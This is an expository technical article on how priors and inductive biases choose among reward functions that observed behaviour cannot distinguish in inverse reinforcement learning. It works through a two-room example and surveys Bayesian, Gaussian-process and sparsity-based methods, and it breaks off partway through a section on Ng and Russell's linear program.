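# How priors and inductive biases choose among reward functions that behavior cannot tell apart

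## The ambiguity and the points at which something settles it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a demonstrator (many papers say "expert") is pursuing from its behavior. It represents this as a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and searching for the behavior that collects the most reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists among the uses of IRL the study of animal behavior and the training of machines on tasks whose reward is hard to write down. Dynamic discrete choice, a related field in economics, estimates people's preferences from sequences of their decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust,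 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of travelers' route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips.

Many reward functions explain the same behavior equally well. A commuter who always takes the early train may want the quiet carriage or the early start, and her travel record fits both. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to Russell, who noted in 1998 that there is no unique answer even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behavior. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods still return a single reward function, so the choice among those that fit must come from something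 other than the data.

### Rewards, policies and models of behavior

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). Later rewards count for less, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value V(s) is the best expected return from state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the difference in expected return between taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards, and acting optimally throughout. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

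To reason backwards from behavior to reward, an IRL method also needs a behavior model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces the demonstrator's actions. Three are standard:

- An optimal demonstrator takes only best actions.
- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often: the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.
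- A maximum causal entropy demonstrator maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomizing between actions. The resulting probabilities have the same exponential form, with values that include the bonuses still to come.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) write in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the third model is the most popular, partly because it lets an algorithm treat a human's poor choices as random mistakes. None of the three models describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate stress that the true relationship between preferences and behavior is far more complicated, and that a wrong model may distort the inferred reward. The ambiguity discussed here is a separate problem, because it remains even when the behavior model is exactly right.

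Given a behavior model, two rewards are equivalent if they give the observed data the same probability. All the rewards equivalent to one another form a reward equivalence class. The feasible set contains every reward consistent with the demonstrator's policy. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, the feasible set is exactly one class when the policy is completely known. Under the optimal model, the set is larger. Cao and colleagues point out that it includes the reward that is constant everywhere, because that reward makes every action optimal.

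### Two rooms and two buttons

A world with two rooms and two buttons is enough to show what an equivalence class can contain. The "stay" button leaves the agent where it is, the "switch" button moves it to the other room, and the discount factor is 0.5. The demonstrator presses "switch" in room 1, then keeps pressing "stay" in room 2.

One explanation is that the demonstrator likes room 2. The room reward represents this preference by giving 1 for each step that begins in room 2 and 0 for each step that begins in room 1, whichever button the agent presses. Another explanation is that the demonstrator has a fixed routine and dislikes leaving it. The imitation reward represents this by giving 0 for the button that the demonstrator presses in each room and −0.5 for the other button.

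They are nevertheless equivalent, because they differ only by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step, where Φ is any function of the states. Along a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, since each room's Φ is added when the agent enters and subtracted when it leaves, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep their ranking. With Φ = 1 for room 1 and Φ = 2 for room 2, the arithmetic is as follows.

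| Room and button | Next room | Room reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, "switch" | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Room 1, "stay" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Room 2, "stay" | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Room 2, "switch" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −1.5 | −0.5 |

The last column is the imitation reward. The potentials 1 and 2 are the values of the two rooms under the room reward, and shaping a reward with its own values always turns it into its advantage function.

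A demonstrator's occasional slips don't help distinguish the room reward from the imitation reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 5 presses the better button about 92 percent of the time in each room under both rewards, because the advantages are the same. Slips do carry information about the size of the reward. If the room reward were 2 instead of 1, the figure would rise to about 99 percent, whereas a flawless demonstrator would act identically in both cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove the general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Behavior under the two noisy models does not determine shaping or fully determine how a reward depends on the next state, while the optimal model leaves open a wider family of transformations that also includes rescaling.

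Cao and colleagues describe the whole class with one formula. If π(a|s) is the policy of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator and λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, then for any function v of the states the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

produces exactly that policy, and v is its value function (here with the bonuses counted in). A reward on two rooms and two buttons consists of four numbers. The policy settles two of them, one probability per room, and the other two are the free values v(1) and v(2). As λ shrinks towards zero, setting v to (0, 0) gives the imitation reward and setting it to (1, 2) gives the room reward. Every other pair of numbers gives another reward that fits just as well.

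Suppose an electrician swaps the wires behind the two buttons, so that "switch" leaves the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. An agent with the room reward presses "stay" in room 1, arrives in room 2 and keeps pressing "switch" there, for a return of 1. An agent with the imitation reward presses "switch" in room 1 because the demonstrator did. It receives 0, the maximum under the imitation reward, and remains in room 1 forever. Its return under the room reward is also 0, the lowest any policy could get. If it starts in room 2, it presses "stay" and moves to room 1. An agent's regret is the return it loses, measured by the true reward, by following its policy instead of the best one. If the room reward is the true one, the imitation agent's regret is 1 from either room.

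Shaping is supposed to be harmless in any environment, but the imitation reward fails here because it is a function of only the room and the button. Its −0.5 for "stay" in room 1 depends on which room the old wiring led to. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the same mechanism. When the next state is a function of state and action, a shaped reward on states and actions absorbs that function, and a change in the dynamics can then take the reward out of its equivalence class. The simplest single-step version of their algorithm converges to the demonstrator's advantage function, which they call a valid but heavily "entangled" reward. In several of their tests with altered environments, this reward merely encouraged mimicry of the old policy.

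A shaped reward that kept the next room as a separate input would still have worked after the rewiring, since it would give a penalty of 0.5 for "switch" in room 1 once that button led nowhere. But nothing in the data favors this version. The step "room 1, switch, room 1" could not occur under the old wiring, so an observer can assign it any reward without changing the fit. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for rewards that may depend on the next state. For any true reward, and any choice of expected values wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward fits the old world perfectly and takes those values in the new one. The rewiring changed every button in every room, so for any behavior in the rewired rooms, some reward that fits the old data makes that behavior optimal.

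### Why more behavior does not revise the choice

A natural reply is to treat the matter as ordinary uncertainty: put a probability distribution over rewards before seeing the behavior (the prior), apply Bayes' rule, and let evidence accumulate in the distribution that results (the posterior). Between equivalence classes this works as it should. Inside a class it does nothing, and the proof takes two lines. Let C be a class and D the data. Every reward in C gives D the same probability, say L, so for any R in C

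p(R | D, C) = p(D | R) p(R) / Σ p(D | R′) p(R′), with the sum over all R′ in C,

= L p(R) / (L Σ p(R′)) = p(R) / Σ p(R′) = p(R | C).

When two reward functions make the observed behavior equally likely, the likelihood cancels out of their posterior odds. Those odds therefore stay equal to the prior odds, however much behavior is observed.

Suppose an observer of the two rooms begins with 30 percent on the room reward, 10 percent on the imitation reward and 60 percent on a reward for pressing "stay" anywhere. The demonstrator's first move is evidence against the third reward, and with enough data its probability goes to zero, leaving 75 percent on the room reward and 25 percent on the imitation reward. The data raise the combined probability of these two rewards from 40 to 100 percent, but the ratio between them remains the three to one set by the observer's prior.

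The result comes from econometrics. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, described it as the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, give the short derivation in general form and trace the idea back to Kadane in 1974. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, an econometric paper on how sensitive such analyses are, calls the part that the data cannot change the "unrevisable component of the prior".

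Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that data can still be informative about a parameter that the likelihood alone does not identify, because the prior may tie it to parameters that the likelihood does identify. The observer above, for example, started with 70 percent of the probability on rewards that depend on the button and ended with 25 percent. The observer learned something about whether the button matters, but only because the data eliminated a rival class, and the split within the surviving class did not change.

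A posterior can be narrow because of the prior rather than the data. Moon and Schorfheide consider an unknown that the data can only place somewhere in an interval. They find that even with unlimited data, a Bayesian credible set can lie strictly inside that interval, while a frequentist confidence set has to extend beyond its ends. A "flat" prior, meant to favor nothing, can also fail to produce a valid posterior. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a statistical treatment of models with unidentified parts, the posterior is a probability distribution only if the prior on the unidentified part, given the identified part, already was one. In the two-room world, the free values v(1) and v(2) can be any numbers, so a flat prior over them has infinite total weight, and the posterior is not a probability distribution however much behavior is observed.

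A different kind of data does help. Cao and colleagues prove that if maximum causal entropy demonstrators share a reward but act under two sufficiently different transition rules, or under two discounts, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. The original and rewired rooms satisfy this condition. A demonstrator who likes room 2 and knows about the new wiring will press "stay" in room 1, while one attached to the routine will press "switch". Comparisons also help. When ranking single steps, someone with the room reward prefers "stay" in room 2 to "switch" in room 1, while someone with the imitation reward is indifferent. But Skalse and colleagues show that even noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments of behavior leave the reward of impossible steps undetermined, and rewiring makes such steps possible.

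### When the choice does no harm

The ambiguity often doesn't matter. If an engineer uses the learned reward only to control an agent in the same two rooms with the same wiring, either the room reward or the imitation reward will do, because both lead to the same policy.

Skalse and colleagues make the condition exact. Let f(R) stand for the data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce in the limit, and g(R) for whatever one wants to compute from the reward. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Choosing among rewards that produce the same data is then harmless, because they all give the same result. Ambiguity tolerance depends on both the data source and the use, so the same learned reward can be adequate for planning in the original environment but worthless for planning after the environment changes.

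This qualifies some common advice. Gleave and Toyer write that differences of scale and shaping can be ignored because they never change the optimal policy, and that the differences to worry about concern states the demonstrations never visited. This is right for a fixed environment. But if the effects of actions can change, two rewards can lead to different behavior even when the demonstrations covered every state. The two-room demonstrator visited both rooms, and the two rewards still favor different actions once the wiring changes.

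Economists have long had to consider changed conditions, because they estimate preferences largely to predict how people will behave under new rules. Denmark has taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and those rates have varied too little over the years to show the effect of a cut. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and computed how they would behave under tax rates that nobody had observed. Estimates that only reproduced past purchases would have been useless for this. Skalse and Abate observe that someone who wants to know what a person values also needs the inferred reward to be that person's own, whereas someone who uses IRL to copy behavior need not care whether it is.

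### Where a choice enters

When the ambiguity matters for the intended use, a method that returns one reward depends on its inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything in the method, stated or not, that leads it to return one reward over others that fit the behavior equally well. It can enter at six main points.

The most visible way to choose among rewards that fit the behavior equally well is an explicit prior, as in Bayesian IRL. An engineer may then keep the whole posterior or take only the MAP estimate, the reward with the highest posterior density. A regularizer, a penalty added to the fitting objective, can also favor some rewards over others without an explicit probability model, for instance by favoring rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The list of features narrows the choice too. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, which excludes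 any reward that depends on anything else. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the ability to build in such linearity and sparsity as one advantage of IRL over copying the policy directly.

In deep IRL a neural network represents the reward, and its inputs, architecture and training procedure all influence which reward is learned. Fu and colleagues deliberately give the network only the state as input, so that it can express only a state-only reward. They prove that under certain conditions on the environment this recovers a true state-only reward up to a constant. This restriction rules out the imitation reward in the two-room example. If the reward cannot depend on the button, the slips of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β imply that the reward in room 2 is exactly 1 higher than in room 1. But the restriction would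 produce the same room reward, with an equally good fit, even if the demonstrator were really following a routine.

Pretraining is a fifth route, in which models or representations learned from other tasks or data carry their biases into the new problem. Finally, a researcher can adopt a convention, a fixed rule that picks one member of each class as its canonical representative. The representative need not be the demonstrator's reward, and a user who forgets this can make mistakes in the rewired rooms.

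A system can also avoid choosing a single reward. Skalse and colleagues say that the common response to the ambiguity is to add assumptions until only one reward is left, and they prefer to describe the ambiguity that remains under the assumptions one actually holds. A system built this way would keep both the room reward and the imitation reward, find after the rewiring that they recommend different buttons, and have to act, ask or wait on that basis. Researchers disagree about whether safety can rest on any of the six ways of choosing when the choice cannot be checked against the data.

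## Stating the preference as an explicit prior

Bayesian researchers accept that the data alone can't settle which of several equivalent rewards to prefer, so they conclude that an engineer should write the preference down as a probability distribution, which others can read and dispute, and report the uncertainty that remains after seeing the behavior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, open with a demonstrator that keeps returning to one state. Its best action there leads at random back to the same state or to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the behavior, and they see no reason to report only one explanation.

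Methods without a stated prior often have one anyway. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proves that five earlier algorithms each compute a MAP estimate for some likelihood and some prior. The prior is Gaussian for one algorithm and uniform for the other four. Under a uniform prior, rewards that fit the behavior equally well tie, so the final choice in those four algorithms depends on something less visible, such as the list of features or the optimizer's starting point.

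### Five priors and the reasons for them

Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They use Q*(s, a), the best expected return after taking action a in state s, instead of the advantage, but the action probabilities are the same. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all observed steps.

They consider only rewards that depend on the state, because IRL problems usually contain little information about the value of single actions and they want to avoid overfitting. They then offer five priors. The first four treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, which they justify by the principle of maximum entropy (assuming no structure without evidence for it).

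| Prior | Shape | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Flat between −Rmax and Rmax | Nothing is known except the range |
| Gaussian | Proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) | In many real problems most states have negligible reward |
| Laplacian | Proportional to exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | The same |
| Beta | High at both ends of the range, low between | In planning problems a few goal states have high reward and most states have low reward |
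| Ising | Rewards of neighboring states are correlated | In an adventure game many details of a state do not affect its reward |

The Beta prior doesn't quite match the reason given for it, because its density is symmetric and so makes high-reward states as likely as low-reward ones. With the Laplacian prior, the MAP estimate is the reward that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns, provided the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its density is proportional to exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)), where the first sum runs over neighboring pairs of states. When J is negative, neighboring states tend to have rewards of the same sign.

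No simple formula gives the mean of the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward on a fine grid and computes the optimal policy. At each step it proposes a neighboring reward and checks whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, a few rounds of policy iteration are usually enough to find one that is. The algorithm then moves to the new reward with certainty if its posterior density is higher than the current reward's, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one. In the long run it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. For a uniform prior on a sufficiently small range, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states.

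That proof uses the likelihood without its normalizer, the sum over actions that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normalizer depends on the reward, and Choi and Kim include it when they write out the same model. Omitting it would give different likelihoods to rewards that produce the same behavior. For instance, adding 1 to the reward of every state would raise the unnormalized likelihood, although the demonstrator would act as before.

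### Planning with the average reward

To act, an agent must turn its posterior over rewards into a policy. Ramachandran and Amir define the policy loss as a policy's regret, taken over all starting states. They prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss under the posterior. A fixed policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to each state, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the posterior mean reward. The loss also depends on the best achievable return, but that is the same whichever policy the agent picks.

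Their theorem concerns the demonstrator's own environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, extend it to an environment with different dynamics and added constraints. The observer from the first section, who ended with 75 percent on the room reward and 25 percent on the imitation reward, can use this version. With those weights, the average reward is −0.125 for "stay" and 0 for "switch" in room 1, and 0.75 for "stay" and 0.625 for "switch" in room 2. After the electrician has swapped the wires, going to room 2 and remaining there gives a return of 0.5, while remaining in room 1 gives 0, so the agent goes to room 2. If the observer had begun with more probability on the imitation reward than on the room reward, the agent would have remained in room 1 under the same theorem.

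In their first experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the true rewards from independent Gaussians. One simulated demonstrator learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policy had a lower loss. Their second experiment used adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. In these games, the Ising prior recovered the rewards more accurately than either the uniform or the Gaussian prior.

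Both results appear only as plots, and all the true rewards were synthetic. The first experiment shows some robustness to a mismatched prior, since the true rewards were not drawn from the uniform prior. The second shows, in games the experimenters generated, that a prior helps when it describes the structure of the problem. Neither experiment tested an agent under changed dynamics, which Ramachandran and Amir list as an open question.

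### A Gaussian prior in the two rooms

The state-only restriction does much of the work in this model, as the two rooms show once an engineer drops it. Suppose she puts an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 on each of the four state-action rewards. With β known and ample data, only one equivalence class survives. In terms of the free values v(1) and v(2), its members are

- room 1, "stay": 0.5v(1) − 0.5
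- room 1, "switch": v(1) − 0.5v(2)
- room 2, "stay": 0.5v(2)
- room 2, "switch": v(2) − 0.5v(1) − 0.5

The Gaussian density is highest where the sum of the four squared rewards is smallest. Setting the derivatives of that sum with respect to v(1) and v(2) to zero gives 1.5v(1) = v(2) and 1.5v(2) − v(1) = 0.5, so v(1) = 0.4 and v(2) = 0.6. The chosen reward, in the order of the list, is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1). Its squares sum to 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the imitation reward and 2 for the room reward. The posterior on this class is Gaussian, so its mean and the MAP estimate are the same point.

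After the buttons are exchanged, an agent with this reward can press "switch" in room 1 and receive 0.1 on every step, for a return of 0.2. Moving to room 2 and remaining there gives −0.3 at once and −0.1 on every later step, for a return of −0.4, so the agent stays in room 1. If it starts in room 2, it leaves, because "stay" gives a reward of 0.3 there and now leads to room 1. Its regret under the room reward is 1 from either room, the same as the imitation agent's.

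With the same Gaussian prior on state-only rewards, where only an added constant remains free, the prior selects rewards of −0.5 for room 1 and 0.5 for room 2, and the agent goes to room 2. The two cases have the same demonstrations, behavior model and family of distributions, and differ only in which quantities the prior covers.

The posterior describes uncertainty as well as a mean. In the rewired rooms, leaving room 1 is best exactly when v(2) − v(1) exceeds 0.5. Under the four-reward prior with standard deviation σ, the posterior for this difference is Gaussian with mean 0.2 and variance 0.8σ². With σ = 1, the probability that leaving is best is about 37 percent. An engineer who saw this figure would know the decision was close, which is the benefit Bayesians claim for reporting uncertainty. But the figure depends on σ, falling to about 25 percent for σ = 0.5 and approaching 50 percent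 as σ grows.

### The posterior mean against the MAP estimate

In most problems the mean and the MAP estimate differ, and Bayesians disagree about which to use. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest may represent the rest poorly. Choi and Kim object that the mean averages over the entire space of rewards, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the behavior, so the optimal policy for the mean reward can contradict what the demonstrator did.

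Their example is a chain of five states with a discount of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the action that can move right is best everywhere, and the demonstrator takes it in every state in the data. The observer infers only the rewards at the two ends, which lie between 0 and 1. With Gaussian priors centered on the true values, an optimal policy for the posterior mean still takes the wrong action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it takes the wrong action in the first two states. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy with both priors.

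The priors in this example are less informative than they look. Each has a variance of 1 on a range of length 1, which makes it nearly flat. After truncation to that range, the prior centered on 0.1 has a mean of about 0.47, and the prior centered on 1 has a mean of about 0.54. The posterior mean therefore starts far from the truth.

The objection also has a limit. Choi and Kim show that the rewards that make a given policy optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such rewards makes that policy optimal too. The mean can contradict the demonstrator only because the Boltzmann model leaves some probability on rewards under which the demonstrator made a mistake, and that probability shrinks with more data. Until then, the disagreement is over how far to trust the demonstrator. Choi and Kim assume an expert who behaves optimally, so they treat a contradiction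 as an error. For someone who expects mistakes, a policy that departs from the demonstrator's may have the lowest expected loss.

Choi and Kim also compared the two summaries in gridworlds where a move fails 30 percent of the time. They divided each grid into regions, drew one reward weight per region from a Gaussian, and gave each method ten demonstrations of 50 steps. They ran every method with a uniform prior and with the Gaussian that generated the weights. The table gives the policy loss and the distance from the true weights for two of their settings. Lower is better in every column.

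| Summary and prior | Distance, 36 weights | Loss, 36 weights | Distance, 64 weights | Loss, 64 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 | 3.78 | 0.35 |
| MAP, uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 | 5.68 | 1.63 |
| Mean, Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| MAP, Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

They write that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures. Their results support this for the Gaussian prior, though the gain in distance is small. With the uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the truth in all four settings where they could run both methods, but the policy loss was lower in three of the four. The choice of prior affected the recovered weights much more than the choice of summary did. Replacing the uniform prior with the true one cut the MAP estimate's distance to the true weights from 4.45 to 0.83. Its policy loss in the same setting hardly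 changed, from 0.13 to 0.16, as expected when the learned reward only has to work in the environment it came from.

The evidence for the MAP estimate is clearer in a simulated car race. The demonstrator valued the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1, and took about 20 steps to finish. Both methods overestimated the value of speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The driver trained on the mean spent longer going fast around the track and took about 33 steps to finish, while the driver trained on the MAP estimate took about 25. With a slower, more careful demonstrator, both methods found weights close to the true ones.

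### Spreading reward over similar states

Independent priors have an obvious weakness: evidence about one state implies nothing about the next, and a state that the demonstrator could never reach keeps its prior. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a prior that links them. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points vary together. For states with feature vectors x and y, theirs is in essence

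k(x, y) = b exp(−½ Σ Λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

where b is the overall variance and Λᵢ is the weight of feature i. States that agree on all the heavily weighted features receive similar rewards. If a weight is near zero, the feature makes almost no difference. The prediction for a new state is a weighted combination of the rewards inferred for known states, with more influence for similar ones.

The algorithm learns the feature weights together with the rewards, under a maximum causal entropy model of the demonstrator. It maximizes the sum of three terms: the fit to the demonstrations, a term that favors simple kernels and rewards that conform to them, and a prior on the weights that pushes most of them towards zero. Rewards in the same equivalence class fit the demonstrations equally well, so the other two terms determine which one the algorithm chooses.

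Levine and colleagues tested the method in grids with randomly placed colored objects. The reward was positive near objects of two particular colors together, negative near one of those colors alone and zero elsewhere. The other colors were irrelevant. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the learned reward performed as well as the true one, even in new grids with the objects rearranged. They also tested the method in a highway simulator, where the demonstrator drove fast except near police vehicles. The method did only modestly better than competing methods on the training road with discrete features, but much better on new roads. It also worked with demonstrations from people.

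These are real tests of generalization, but Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for methods with linear rewards, and they expect such methods to do about as well when good linear features are available. The transfer tests changed the layout but not the effects of the actions, so they resemble moving the furniture in the two rooms more than rewiring the buttons. The algorithm returns a single best estimate of the reward, although Levine and colleagues suggest a later version could use the uncertainty in that estimate to avoid unfamiliar states or ask for more demonstrations.

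A small extension of the Gaussian calculation shows how a kernel affects the agent's choice in the rewired rooms. The rewards for the two buttons in each room now have prior correlation ρ, while rewards in different rooms remain independent. At ρ = 0 this is the earlier state-action prior, and as ρ approaches 1 it becomes the state-only prior. Repeating the minimization gives v(2) − v(1) = (1 + ρ)/(5 − 3ρ), which passes 0.5 at ρ = 0.6, so the agent stays in room 1 below that value and goes to room 2 above it. An engineer who believes that people usually care about where they are can therefore choose how much weight to give that belief, without ruling out rewards that depend on the button. She cannot determine ρ from the demonstrator's behavior, because all of it is compatible with every value between 0 and 1.

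### Whether a uniform prior is neutral

Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards favors some behaviors over others, even though an engineer with no such beliefs might choose it to avoid favoring anything. For example, a world might have two states. In the first, one action stays and the other moves to the second state, where both actions stay. This gives four deterministic policies. If the discount is close to 1, staying in the first state is optimal only when its reward exceeds both rewards available in the second. Under a uniform prior on the cube of rewards between −1 and 1, this happens a third of the time. Each of the two policies that stay in the first state is therefore optimal in one sixth of the cube, and each of the two that move is optimal in one third. Before seeing any behavior, an observer with this prior would expect the demonstrator to move.

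Restricting the reward to states can make the imbalance worse. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, which has the same layout as the two rooms, a demonstrator who presses "switch" in both rooms and walks back and forth forever is optimal only if the rooms have exactly equal rewards. A uniform prior gives that event probability zero. The noisy behavior models have a similar problem. Averaging over all possible transition rules removes the imbalance for optimal demonstrators, but a demonstrator acts under only one rule.

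They correct this by limiting the values and advantages that the reward produces, rather than the range of each reward, and putting a uniform distribution on all rewards within those limits. For optimal demonstrators, they also vary the limit on the values with the policy, because policies would otherwise occupy different volumes. They prove that every deterministic policy then has the same weight. For the two noisy models, the same holds for every policy that gives each action at least some minimum probability.

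These priors have averages that an engineer can write down without any sampling. Up to scale and an added constant, the average over the rewards that fit the demonstrator is:

- For an optimal demonstrator, 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other action in visited states, and 1 divided by the number of actions in unvisited states.
- For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator who visits every state, log π(a|s).
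- For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who visits every state, log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the probability of the most likely action in s.

All three reward an agent for repeating what the demonstrator did. This follows from the formula for the equivalence class, in which every member consists of a part fixed by the policy and a part built from the free values v. The limits on v are symmetric around zero, so the free part averages to zero, leaving only the fixed part. In the two rooms, the Boltzmann formula gives the imitation reward exactly, once the scale is restored.

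If an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has visited every state, planning with the average reward in any new environment without added constraints returns the demonstrator's favorite actions, regardless of what those actions do there. IRL then has no advantage over copying the policy. Planning makes a difference only when the demonstrator has not visited some states or when a constraint prevents the agent from repeating the old actions.

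The logarithmic reward has a poor reputation because Fu and colleagues found that it can fail in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli reply that they address the case where no further assumption, such as a state-only reward, is available, and that the logarithmic reward then minimizes the average error. This is correct for their average, which gives every policy equal weight. But that is only one kind of neutrality, and they prove that their priors can favor some policies over others once the environment changes. They present the prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real rewards follow it. In the two-room example, the prior treats all policies alike and leads to the explanation that the demonstrator cares about buttons.

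Their simulations show this in a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent can press one of four arrows to move or stay put. In the new environment, each arrow moves the agent in the opposite direction. One demonstrator walked right for a few steps and then stopped. The agent that planned with the average reward tried to press the same arrows as the demonstrator in the same cells. It behaved much like a second agent, built to match the demonstrator's frequencies of states and actions as closely as the new environment allowed. The main difference was that the second agent gave more weight to cells the demonstrator visited often. Results were similar with randomized demonstrators. The simulations did not score any policy against a true reward, so they leave open whether the demonstrator would have wanted the agent to press the same arrows.

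Faster computation does not settle which prior to use. Lazzati and Metelli describe the main samplers, from PolicyWalk to ValueWalk (Bajgar and colleagues, 2024), as ways to approximate the average reward for almost any prior. Variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, also need a prior. Lazzati and Metelli object that the priors in common use either rely on domain knowledge or favor some policies without a reason. Ramachandran and Amir, and Choi and Kim, each compared priors on a fixed task. In both studies, the most accurate rewards came from the prior that the experimenters had matched to rewards they had created.

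## Preferring sparse, simple or wide-margin rewards

An engineer can also leave out the probability distribution and ask for the simplest reward that fits the behavior. Most tasks have few goals. A delivery robot has one destination and a handful of things to avoid, so a reward that is zero almost everywhere seems more likely than one with a separate value for every situation. It should also transfer better to new settings, since a robot rewarded for reaching its destination can find another route when a corridor closes. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, appeal to Occam's razor and add that less erratic rewards are easier to interpret.

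In a large environment, equivalent rewards can differ greatly in sparsity. Suppose an agent in a grid of 100 cells can move in four directions or stay put, and a demonstrator heads for one goal cell. A reward of 1 for every step that begins in the goal is nonzero for five of the 500 pairs of cell and action. The equivalent imitation reward, which penalizes every action the demonstrator avoids, is nonzero for at least 297, because at most two of the five actions are best in each of the other 99 cells. Counting nonzero entries therefore favors the goal reward, regardless of what one believes about demonstrators.

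### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first describe every reward that makes a known policy optimal and then choose among them with what they call natural heuristics. In the basic version the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator's action is best exactly when it leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition this way. In matrix form it is

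(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the vector of state rewards, P\* is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R is the vector of state values under the demonstrator's policy.

These inequalities are linear in R, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. Researchers call such a reward degenerate, because it fits the behavior by making every policy optimal. To avoid it, the program maximizes

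Σₛ [Q(s, a\*) − max Q(s, a)] − w Σₛ |R(s)|,

where a\* is the demonstrator's action in s, the maximum runs over the other actions, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking a once and following the demonstrator afterwards. The bracket is the margin over the next-best action. Maximizing it selects rewards under which the demonstrator had strong reasons for each choice. But doubling a reward doubles its margins, so the program also needs a cap on the size of each R(s).

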